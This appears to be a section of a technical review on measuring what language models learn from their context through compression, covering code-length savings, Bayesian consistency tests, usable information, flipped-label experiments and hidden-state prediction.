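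Niu and colleagues also found that models copied patterns of rare tokens less accurately than patterns of common ones. For Pythia 12B, the correlation between accuracy and a token's position in the vocabulary was −0.76, and rarer tokens tend to come later in the vocabulary. So the weights affect how well a model uses its context even when they contain nothing about the particular text. Niu and colleagues don't dispute Golchin and colleagues' finding that recall also happens.

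### When the context and the weights disagree

An easier check is to change a fact in A. If the newspaper report gives the flood's height as four metres, we can change it to six and measure the code length of "four metres" in the magazine report. The code length should rise if the model was relying on A, but change little if the model was recalling the magazine report from its weights.

The check can fail with well-known facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave models false statements about capital cities, such as that Poland's capital is London, and then asked for the capital. The models were more likely to give the memorised answer when the country or the false capital appeared often in training data. The wording of the question and the addition of unrelated prose also affected the answers. A model may therefore ignore a changed fact even though it can use the context for less familiar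 ones.

How much a model relies on its context also depends on how it was trained. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Information Abundance Paradox* (also known as *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*) that a model is less likely to store information in its weights if the same information is available in its input during training. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions in fields such as law and health, with eight documents in front of each question. When more of these documents came from the question's field, the models did better in later tests with helpful documents, but worse with misleading documents or none.

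Researchers trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on long books, changing only the context length. Models trained with about 2,048 tokens of context were the most accurate at answering questions without supporting text, and accuracy fell when the context was longer.

Their theoretical argument is that a longer context can't raise the minimum amount of information a model needs in its weights to reach a given error rate, because the model can ignore the extra text and do equally well with the same weights. A longer context may lower that minimum. This doesn't prove that training will find the solution with less information in the weights, but the experiments suggest that it often moves in that direction.

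A larger context saving can therefore mean that a model learned less in training, not that it uses its context better. Suppose one model needs 1,000 bits to encode B alone and 800 bits after reading A, while another needs 1,100 and 800. The second model saves 300 bits and the first saves 200, but they predict B equally well after reading A. Researchers who compare models should report both code lengths as well as their difference.

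## How much of the shared information can a real model use?

Mutual information is symmetric, so a newspaper report on a flood holds as much information about a magazine report as the magazine report does about it. It also doesn't depend on how much computation is needed to use the shared information, so two texts can share thousands of bits even if nobody could work out one from the other in a billion years. A language model has limited computing power for each token, so the number of bits it saves on the magazine report by reading the newspaper report first may differ from the number it saves in the reverse order.

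### Swapping the two texts

Suppose that the order of two texts carries no information, as with two records of the same coin. For an ideal predictor, the total code length is then the same in either order:

L(A) + L(B|A) = L(B) + L(A|B).

Both sides equal −log₂ p(A, B), because p(A) p(B|A) and p(B) p(A|B) both equal p(A, B). Rearranging the terms shows that A saves as many bits on B as B saves on A.

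For example, let A be three heads and B be three heads followed by a tail, with every bias of the coin equally likely at the start.

| Order | First text | Second text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2.00 bits | 3.81 bits | 5.81 bits |
| B, then A | 4.32 bits | 1.49 bits | 5.81 bits |

B takes 4.32 bits alone and 3.81 after A, while A takes 2.00 alone and 1.49 after B. The saving is 0.51 bits in either order.

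A language model needn't obey p(A) p(B|A) = p(B) p(A|B), as *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) points out. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that a predictor's estimates of shared information are symmetric for every possible source only if its probabilities obey this equation. The mutual information is the same in both directions, so any difference between the two average savings must come from the model's errors. Equal savings are less informative, because the errors might be the same size in both directions.

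Most real texts have a natural order. A story in which the river rises and the council then closes the bridge is more likely than one that tells the same events backwards, and a good model should need fewer bits to encode it. Taguchi (2026), in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path*, makes a related objection to a measure that compares a text's probability with that of the same sentences in reverse order. GPT-2 gave a clearly higher probability to the original order on five collections of four-sentence passages, but this doesn't show that the model is inconsistent, because the reversed passage is a different text.

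A better test keeps the text the same and changes the order in which a model predicts its tokens. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that every order gives the same code length if the probabilities are right. An ordinary language model can only predict forwards, so researchers have trained a separate model for each direction.

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) compared transformers of about 405 million parameters trained to predict text forward and backward. The backward model's loss was higher by 0.76% in English (about 0.03 bits per token) and 2.65% in French (about 0.11 bits per token). The gap grew with context length and was much smaller in very small models.

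Luo and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons of forward and backward models contained errors, such as leaving out the marker at the start of a text or training a new tokenizer on reversed text. When they trained 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers without these errors, the forward models still did slightly better than the backward ones, and the gap widened with model size. Models that predicted the tokens in a fixed scrambled order did far worse, although scrambling in a known order removes no information. Luo and colleagues attribute this to attention, which favours certain positions, such as nearby tokens.

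These results show that transformers learn some orders more easily than others, but they don't show whether a single model is consistent. Taguchi comes closer to testing this with masked models, which can fill in missing tokens in any order, so one model can predict the same text in both directions. A consistent model would give both directions the same code length. Two masked models gave different results on identical texts, and Taguchi concludes that the measure reflects the model's inconsistency rather than a property of the text.

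Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would use one ordinary language model to encode two texts that have no natural order, once in each order. This would take only two runs per pair. Until someone does it, it is sensible to report savings in both directions. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* did something similar for pairs of words by adding the two scores, and found that using only one of them gave very similar overall results.

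### The martingale property

Another test of consistency lets a model continue a sequence and checks whether its own output changes its predictions on average. Suppose a coin has landed heads six times in eight flips. With every bias equally likely at the start, the ideal prediction for the ninth flip is 70% heads. To predict the tenth flip without seeing the ninth, we can consider both possibilities:

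0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7.

The prediction is again 70%. This is the martingale property: imagined flips contain no new information, so they can't change the prediction on average.

Suppose a model also predicts 70% for the ninth flip, but moves to 80% after a head and 60% after a tail. Its average prediction for the tenth flip is 74%. If it generates flips and reads them back, its predictions will drift even though it has received no new data. Its code lengths also depend on the order of the flips. A head followed by a tail takes −log₂(0.7 × 0.2) = 2.84 bits, and a tail followed by a head takes 2.47. The ideal predictor needs 2.39 bits in either order.

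Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave a model 50 coin flips, let it generate either 25 or 100 more, and compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian predictor. With 25 flips, most models stayed within the range, although GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. With 100 flips, results fell outside the range more often. Most models also failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records written in words.

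Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their conclusion is convincing for exact Bayesian inference, since any exact Bayesian predictor of independent observations must have the martingale property. The long continuations are weaker evidence about how a model uses the data it was given, because small failures accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of going wrong within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. A compression test doesn't have this problem, because the model always predicts from the true text.

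*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* replies that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, which real models don't reach. This is a fair defence, but it means we can't determine from the theory alone how close a particular model comes.

Small transformers can use nearly all of the shared information, as in the earlier tests on artificial sources. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained one on flips of coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They gave it 32 flips, including five 1s, and had it generate many continuations. They treated the share of 1s in each completed sequence as a sample of the biases implied by the model's predictions, and these samples closely followed the exact Bayesian answer. In a harder task, a transformer trained on only eight rules matched neither of two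 Bayesian predictors on unfamiliar data. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or their method was at fault, and they don't know whether the method works for large language models.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the martingale test to models that answer the same question repeatedly. It reports that their predictions drift, sometimes temporarily, but enough to matter in practice. To reduce the drift, it proposes seeding the sequence of answers and training models for more coherent predictions.

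### The price of inconsistency in bits

A model can fail the martingale test and still compress well. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, therefore measured how many extra bits a model needs compared with an ideal Bayesian predictor. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.020 extra bits for the next flip and Qwen2.5-14B needed 0.011. These figures use the models' probabilities of 0 and 1 mixed with 1% uniform guessing, which prevents extremely long codes.

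With four flips, the models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequency of heads. This is useful evidence because the two methods give almost the same answer after hundreds of flips.

An excess of 0.011 bits per token can hide a real saving, because the information that texts share can be spread just as thinly. In the earlier shared-coin example, text A saves 3.9 bits on 1,000 flips, or about 0.004 bits per flip. If an excess of 0.011 bits persisted throughout text B, it would add up to 11 bits, although some of it would cancel out when we subtract one code length from the other.

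Chlon and colleagues also isolated the extra code length that comes from presenting evidence in an arbitrary order. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% with the evidence in one order and 80% in another. The average code length is 0.529 bits, but if we average the probabilities first, we get 70%, which takes 0.515 bits. Averaging the probabilities first never gives a longer code than the average of the separate runs, and the difference is the extra length due to order sensitivity.

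On 3,059 questions with 3 to 60 pieces of evidence each, the penalty from order sensitivity was about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B. The tenfold difference suggests that the transformer architecture doesn't fix the size of this penalty. It disappeared in small transformers trained without any representation of position. But removing order sensitivity can make predictions worse. On a task where the first example mattered most, resetting the position numbers within each example raised Qwen's loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats.

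### Shared information that is out of reach

Encryption can make all of the shared information useless to a model, whereas inconsistency usually wastes only part of it. Suppose text A is a newspaper report of 1,000 characters with about 1,000 bits of information, and text B is the same report encrypted with a random 128-bit key. B is 8,000 bits long and looks random.

A predictor with unlimited computing power could try every key. It would need about 1,128 bits for B alone, enough to specify the report and the key, and only 128 bits after reading A. A language model that doesn't have the key and can't break the cipher needs all 8,000 bits, whether or not it has read A.

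| Predictor and key | B alone | B after A | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing, 128-bit key | 1,128 | 128 | 1,000 |
| Language model, 128-bit key | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Unlimited computing, 8,000-bit random key | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

In the last row, the key is as long as the encrypted text, so B could be the encryption of any report of that length. A and B then share no information. The language model would save nothing in this case either, so a saving of zero doesn't show whether A and B share no information or share information that the model can't use.

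Pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random, raise the same problem. The true entropy of the string is only the length of the seed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that an output of n bits has an apparent entropy of nearly n bits to any predictor whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

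Suppose A is a 128-bit seed and B is its 10,000-bit output, and no feasible computation can recover any part of the seed from the output. If A is in the context, how much it shortens the model's encoding of B depends on what the model can compute.

| Predictor | A saves on B | B saves on A |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing | 128 bits | 128 bits |
| Can run the generator but not reverse it | 10,000 bits | 0 |
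| Cannot run the generator | 0 | 0 |

The mutual information is 128 bits in every row. The seed saves the predictor in the second row far more than that, because without it the predictor uses thousands of bits to encode a string that is actually simple. The symmetry can therefore fail completely for a limited predictor.

Finzi and colleagues observed a milder version of this in trained transformers. They used rule 30, a cellular automaton that updates each cell in a row of 0s and 1s based on the current values of that cell and its two neighbours. When the models predicted the row eight steps later from the starting row, their loss reached the theoretical minimum. When they predicted the starting row from the later one, their loss stayed above the minimum. In another experiment, the models had to predict the row after 48 steps and made no progress in training, even though the starting row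 completely determined the answer.

### Usable information and epiplexity

In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of usable information, also called V-information, that takes such limits into account. It considers a restricted family of predictors, V, and asks how much text A helps the best of them:

I_V(A → B) = H_V(B) − H_V(B|A).

H_V(B) is the lowest average code length that any predictor in the family achieves for B alone, and H_V(B|A) is the lowest when the predictors are also given A. The V-information from A to B is the difference, H_V(B) − H_V(B|A). If the family contains every possible predictor, this equals the ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the V-information from A to B can differ from that from B to A, as in the seed example. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention V-information as one way to understand why forward and backward models differ.

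Computation can also create usable information. For predictors that can't break the cipher, the encrypted report has no usable information about the original. If someone with enough computing power breaks the cipher and gives these predictors the decrypted text, about 1,000 bits become usable. The mutual information hasn't increased, because the decrypted text was computed entirely from the encrypted report.

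A particular language model's context saving differs from V-information, which uses the best predictor in the family for each of the two code lengths. A model might save nothing on B even if another model of the same size, trained differently, would save a lot.

Finzi and colleagues go a step further and separate the structure that a limited observer can learn from what still looks random to it. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

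|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average code length of the data X when the program predicts it. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining code length is its time-bounded entropy. In practice, the researchers estimate both by training neural networks. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve during training and the final loss.

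They compared three cellular automata by training language models to predict each one's state after 48 steps. Rule 15 is simple and the models learned it quickly, so its entropy and epiplexity were both low. Rule 30 had high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the models learned nothing. Rule 54 had the most epiplexity, and the loss kept falling with longer training. All three rules are about equally short to write down, so a rule's length is a poor guide to how much a limited learner can get from its output.

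Epiplexity measures what a model would learn in training, not what a frozen model gains from its context. But we can calculate the time-bounded entropy of B with and without A. The difference corresponds to the context saving, but for the best program within the time limit.

### What a zero saving proves

If text A saves a model no bits on text B, the model gained nothing overall from what the texts share. It could still have saved 20 bits on some tokens and lost 20 on others, so the individual tokens need checking too. If there was no gain on any token, the model didn't use shared information to improve its predictions, though the texts may still share a great deal.

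Trying a stronger model, or letting the same model work through A before it predicts B, may reveal a saving that the first test missed. If neither does, the texts are more likely to be unrelated, but a good cipher could still connect them without either test detecting it. Researchers can be certain that two texts share nothing only when they know how both were made, for instance because they drew them independently at random.

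Giving the model the key to a suspected cipher does not settle the question, because the key adds information of its own. With the 8,000-bit random key in its context, a model that could apply it would predict B perfectly from A, even though A and B share no information without it.

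## What does a compression saving reveal about what a model learned during inference?

In the earlier examples, copying 500 random tokens saved nearly 7,800 bits, while making almost perfect use of 1,000 coin flips saved only 3.9 bits. The saving depends largely on how many bits text B takes without text A, and that number has little to do with how much the model has to work out.

Loss can also fall steeply when there is nothing to copy and no rule to find. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) tested models on strings of random tokens from a restricted alphabet. After 100 tokens, Llama 2 models put almost all their probability on tokens from that alphabet. If the alphabet has 26 letters and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, learning which letters the string uses lowers the ideal code length from 15.0 to 4.7 bits per token. The model has nothing else to learn from the string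 because the letters are random.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found much the same with labels. The prompts labelled descriptions of animals, as in "barks, fetches sticks: dog". Liu replaced the labels with a random mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". For the next label, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on these five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". If a model divides that probability evenly among the five words, encoding another nonsense label takes 2.9 to 3.6 bits, compared with 15.6 bits for a random token from a vocabulary of 50,000.

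Liu argues that this contradicts Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, because a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from varied nonsense. But although the labels give no information about the animals, they give a lot about which words follow the colon, and an ideal predictor would use that too.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition from task learning. A model recognises a task if it works out from the examples that it should, say, judge the sentiment of film reviews, and then relies on what it knows from training. It learns a task if it picks up a pairing of inputs and labels that it didn't already know. With recognition alone, the prediction for a new input x doesn't depend on which label goes with which example:

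p(y | x, labelled examples) = p(y | x, inputs, labels).

Shuffling the labels among the examples therefore doesn't affect a model that only recognises the task. In the invented warehouse, the same shuffle reduced list A's saving on the shelf letters from 15 bits to 10.

Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets, using correct labels, random labels, or numbers that they reassigned to the classes in each prompt. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 percentage points above chance after eight examples, but larger models and more examples hardly improved the results. With numbers as labels, small models gained little from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with correct labels.

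Large models could already learn a new pairing of labels and meanings in 2023, but the new information may have been tiny. If a model already treats 0 and 1 as standing for positive and negative, it only has to learn which is which, which takes 1 bit and one clear example. If there are 1,024 equally plausible ways to sort the sentences into two groups, and either group could be 0, the model needs 11 bits. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may be mapping the new labels back to concepts from training, which they say could count as an advanced form of recognition.

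### What the curves would look like

Pan and colleagues measured accuracy, not bits, but we can work out how recognition and learning would appear in a curve of code length against number of examples. Suppose that there are two labels, and that a model which has recognised the task gives the usual label a probability of 90%. After many examples, the next label in the list takes the following number of bits:

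| Labels in the examples | The model only recognises the task | The model learns the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.15 | near 0 |
| Random | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| Flipped | 3.32 | near 0 |
| Arbitrary symbols | 1.00 | near 0 |

All the curves probably fall at first, as the model learns the layout and which two labels are used. If the model only recognises the task, they then level off. With flipped labels, the curve may instead rise as the model recognises the task and becomes more confident in the usual labels, and fall again only if it learns the swap.

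Correct labels are a poor test of learning during inference, because recognition alone leaves only 0.15 bits per label that learning could save. Arbitrary symbols are a better test, because a model can get below 1 bit per symbol only by using the pairing between inputs and symbols.

The speed of the fall is less informative than the level it reaches. An abrupt fall may come from learning rather than recognition, because even an ideal learner can improve abruptly once it has enough evidence, as with the coin flips that repeated a short pattern.

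### Flipped labels

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested how eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters respond to examples with flipped labels. With eight correctly labeled examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct judged the sentiment of film reviews with 92.5% accuracy. With eight flipped examples, 52.6% of its answers matched the flipped labels. That figure would have been below 10% if the model had only recognized the task, and above 90% if it had fully learned the swap.

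Krishna Kumar concludes that examples can't override the meanings of labels at this scale, and cites a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are more useful because they show that the examples had an effect. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. However, 52.6% accuracy is about what guessing would give, so the model might have learned the swap for some reviews or just lost confidence in the usual labels.

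The probabilities can distinguish these cases. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) measured them on prompts containing 12 examples with labels such as "animal" and "food", either correct or swapped. For each prompt, they computed the margin, which is the log-probability of the label consistent with the examples minus that of the other label. They then calculated R, the part of the margin that follows the examples, as half the sum of the normal and swapped margins, and P, the part that follows the meaning of the words, as half the difference.

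If only the two labels are possible, a margin of m nats corresponds to a code length of log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ) bits. The last two columns below use this formula and the average margins to estimate how many bits R saves per label, compared with a model that has the same P but ignores the pairing.

| Qwen3 base model | R (nats) | P (nats) | Saving from R, normal labels (bits) | Saving from R, swapped labels (bits) |
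|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.22 | 1.65 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.11 | 2.98 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.08 | 3.76 |

In the largest model, the examples multiply the odds in favour of their own label by about 50, compared with 3 in the smallest. But with normal labels the larger model saves fewer bits, because it would have predicted the label well without the examples. With swapped labels, the same influence saves nearly 50 times as many bits. Using the saving on normal labels to measure learning would therefore rank these four models in reverse order.

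R isn't a pure measure of learning either. Instruction tuning raised it from 2.87 to 7.30 nats in the 4B model, but P also rose, from 2.52 to 6.75. The model became more confident in both directions, and the balance between the examples and the meanings of the words hardly changed.

Gao and Gao also traced how the models do this. In the 4B model, about 20 attention heads in the middle layers record at each label the class of the sentence before it. About 90 later heads find labels whose recorded class matches the new sentence and copy them, so the model looks up labels by meaning. The study covered two classes at a time and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may do something more elaborate. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that recognition and learning depend on separate attention heads, based on experiments that removed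 each kind.

### Scrambled inputs

Replacing the labels leaves the inputs readable, so a model can still recognise film reviews and guess the task. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, therefore replaced words in the inputs. In a reversible version, each replaced word always had the same substitute, so every "school" might become "apple". In an irreversible version, they picked a new random substitute each time a word appeared. Both versions replaced the same words, so a model that does better on the reversible one must be using the consistency of the replacements.

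These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the sentiment of Amazon reviews, with 60% of the vocabulary scrambled:

| Examples | Irreversible | Reversible | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.1% | 67.8% | 4.7 |
| 20 | 64.7% | 72.3% | 7.6 |
| 50 | 72.5% | 82.6% | 10.1 |

The difference grows with the number of examples, as it should if the model is learning something. In a compression test, the code length of the labels would fall faster with the reversible cipher, widening the gap between the two curves. The differences were much smaller on two tasks, sentence completion and pronoun resolution. A 70-billion-parameter model showed no larger difference than the 8-billion-parameter one.

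However, if "today" always replaces "love", the model could use the association between "today" and positive reviews without deciphering anything. Fang and colleagues also chose examples that contained the scrambled words of the test review, which would make it easier for the model to reuse the label of a matching example.

### Predicting hidden states

Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) wanted a measure that is high only when a model works something out from its input. In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, they measured how well a model can predict its own hidden states, the internal values that pass from one layer to the next. They didn't use next-token loss because it is also high for random noise, which gives the model nothing to work out.

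They inserted an extra layer, called a PHi layer, into the network. At each token t, it converts the hidden state hₜ into a distribution q over a compressed code zₜ. A separate predictor sees only the earlier codes and produces its own distribution p for zₜ. The PHi loss is the divergence between the two:

PHi loss = D[q(zₜ | hₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)].

The PHi loss measures how many nats of information the new hidden state adds beyond what the predictor predicted. The later layers receive only the codes. Training minimises the sum of the next-token loss and the PHi loss, so putting information in the code lowers the total only if it improves the prediction of later tokens enough to offset the added PHi loss.

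The main test used artificial languages. Each one comes from a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that moves at random between a few states and emits a token with every move. To describe an automaton with n states, m possible moves and v tokens takes m(2 log₂ n + log₂ v) bits, plus the bits for choosing the tokens. With 6 states, 12 moves and 8 tokens, that is about 98 bits. Herrmann and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on a mixture of four tasks:

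| Text | Next-token loss | PHi loss |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised random strings | Low | Low |
| Languages from ten memorised automata | Low | Low |
| A language from a new automaton | Medium | High |
| Random tokens | High | Low |

The PHi loss was high only for the new language, which is also the only case that requires the model to work out a rule during inference. In the second row, the model just has to recognize which of ten familiar automata produced the text.

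Herrmann and colleagues treat copying as an unsolved problem for their measure. When every random string appeared twice, the transformer's PHi loss was fairly high, because the codes have to carry each random token for the model to repeat it later. The loss was clearly lower than for a new language, however. Herrmann and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is probably because a second occurrence adds nothing to what the model has already stored. With a new language, the PHi loss was highest in the later parts of the text. The comparison also depends on how much of the text is copied, since the score per token would fall if copies made up more or less than half of it.

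Across 1,000 automata that were new to the model, more complex automata tended to produce a higher PHi loss, even when the next-token loss was the same. The partial correlation was 0.37, so complexity accounts for about 14% of the variation in PHi loss that next-token loss leaves unexplained. PHi loss therefore adds information, but it isn't a reliable measure of how complicated a rule the model has learned from one text.

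The evidence from a real language model is weaker. Herrmann and colleagues added a PHi layer to Llama 3.2 3B without changing the other weights. Unfamiliar fiction and code had a higher PHi loss than software licences, multiplication tables and shuffled words. But the researchers concentrated on placing the PHi layer after layers 18 to 24, partly because the differences were clearest there. On mathematics problems, the partial correlation between PHi loss and difficulty was only 0.079. The hidden states also take far more bits to encode than the tokens, so we can't subtract a PHi loss from a context saving to find out how much of the saving was learning.

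### Compression and ability

A different question is whether models that compress better are also more capable. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and measured how many bits per character each model needed on recent web text, code and mathematical papers. The correlation between average score and average bits per character was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the scores with a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

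The correlation depended on the type of text. It was much weaker between mathematics scores and compression of general web text, and between knowledge scores and compression of code. The mathematics analysis excluded three Qwen models because they had probably trained on benchmark questions.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear straight-line relationship between compression and coding ability among newer coding models. They then trained the models briefly to answer in a standard format and tested them on more languages and tasks. In these tests, code length correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, so better compressors were better at coding, but the relationship was curved.

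This seems to conflict with the 2024 findings of Hurwitz and colleagues, who classified each test text using the labels of its nearest examples, measured by normalised compression distance. A language model with 169 million parameters compressed two of their datasets, AG News and DBpedia, to 24.8% of their original size, while gzip compressed them to 78.5% and 82.4%. The model classified AG News better than gzip did but DBpedia worse. Two other small language models showed the same pattern.

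Both results can be true because a distance depends on the difference between code lengths, not on how short they are. In this invented example, text X is about sport, and each of the three texts has the same compressed size on its own:

| Compressor | Each text alone | X with another sports text | X with a business text | Nearest to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 800 | 1,560 | 1,580 | Sports text |
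| Language model | 250 | 490 | 488 | Business text |

The language model compresses everything far better, but it saves slightly more on the business text, perhaps because both articles mention the same city. Another sports text may also help it less, since it already learned in training how sports reports are written.

*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) explains how perplexity can get worse in a model shrunk to save memory while its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stays the same. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability, while perplexity depends on how high the probabilities are. If shrinking makes every answer less probable by the same factor, perplexity gets worse but the top answer doesn't change. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on one benchmark to 0.20 on another.

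Neither the benchmark studies nor the distance study measures learning from context directly. Huang and colleagues counted total bits, with at most 1,900 tokens of context, so a model could score well even if it made poor use of a related document.

### Information in context and in the weights

A model can also acquire the same information by training on it. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Lampinen and colleagues found in 2025 that language models generalise differently, and often more broadly, from information in their context than from fine-tuning. The review suggests that a model can use everything it learned in pretraining to interpret a text in its context, whereas fine-tuning changes that knowledge and may fit it too closely to a narrow set of data.

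The code length of the original text can't reveal this difference. After fine-tuning on the newspaper report about the flood, a model might need almost no bits to encode that report and still fail to predict the farmers' detour in the magazine report. A more informative test would measure the code length of the magazine report twice, once with the newspaper report in context and once after fine-tuning on it. Ideally, the test would focus on consequences that the newspaper report doesn't state.

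Evaluations that test only what is in the weights can badly underestimate what a model can do with the right input. In Krishna Kumar's tests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Its accuracy was 40.6% with no examples, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and 78.4% with eight correctly labeled examples. Eight examples with flipped labels still raised accuracy to 71.6%, so the model could get most of the improvement without correct labels. Researchers need to run the same kind of check on a fall in loss before they can say what the model learned.
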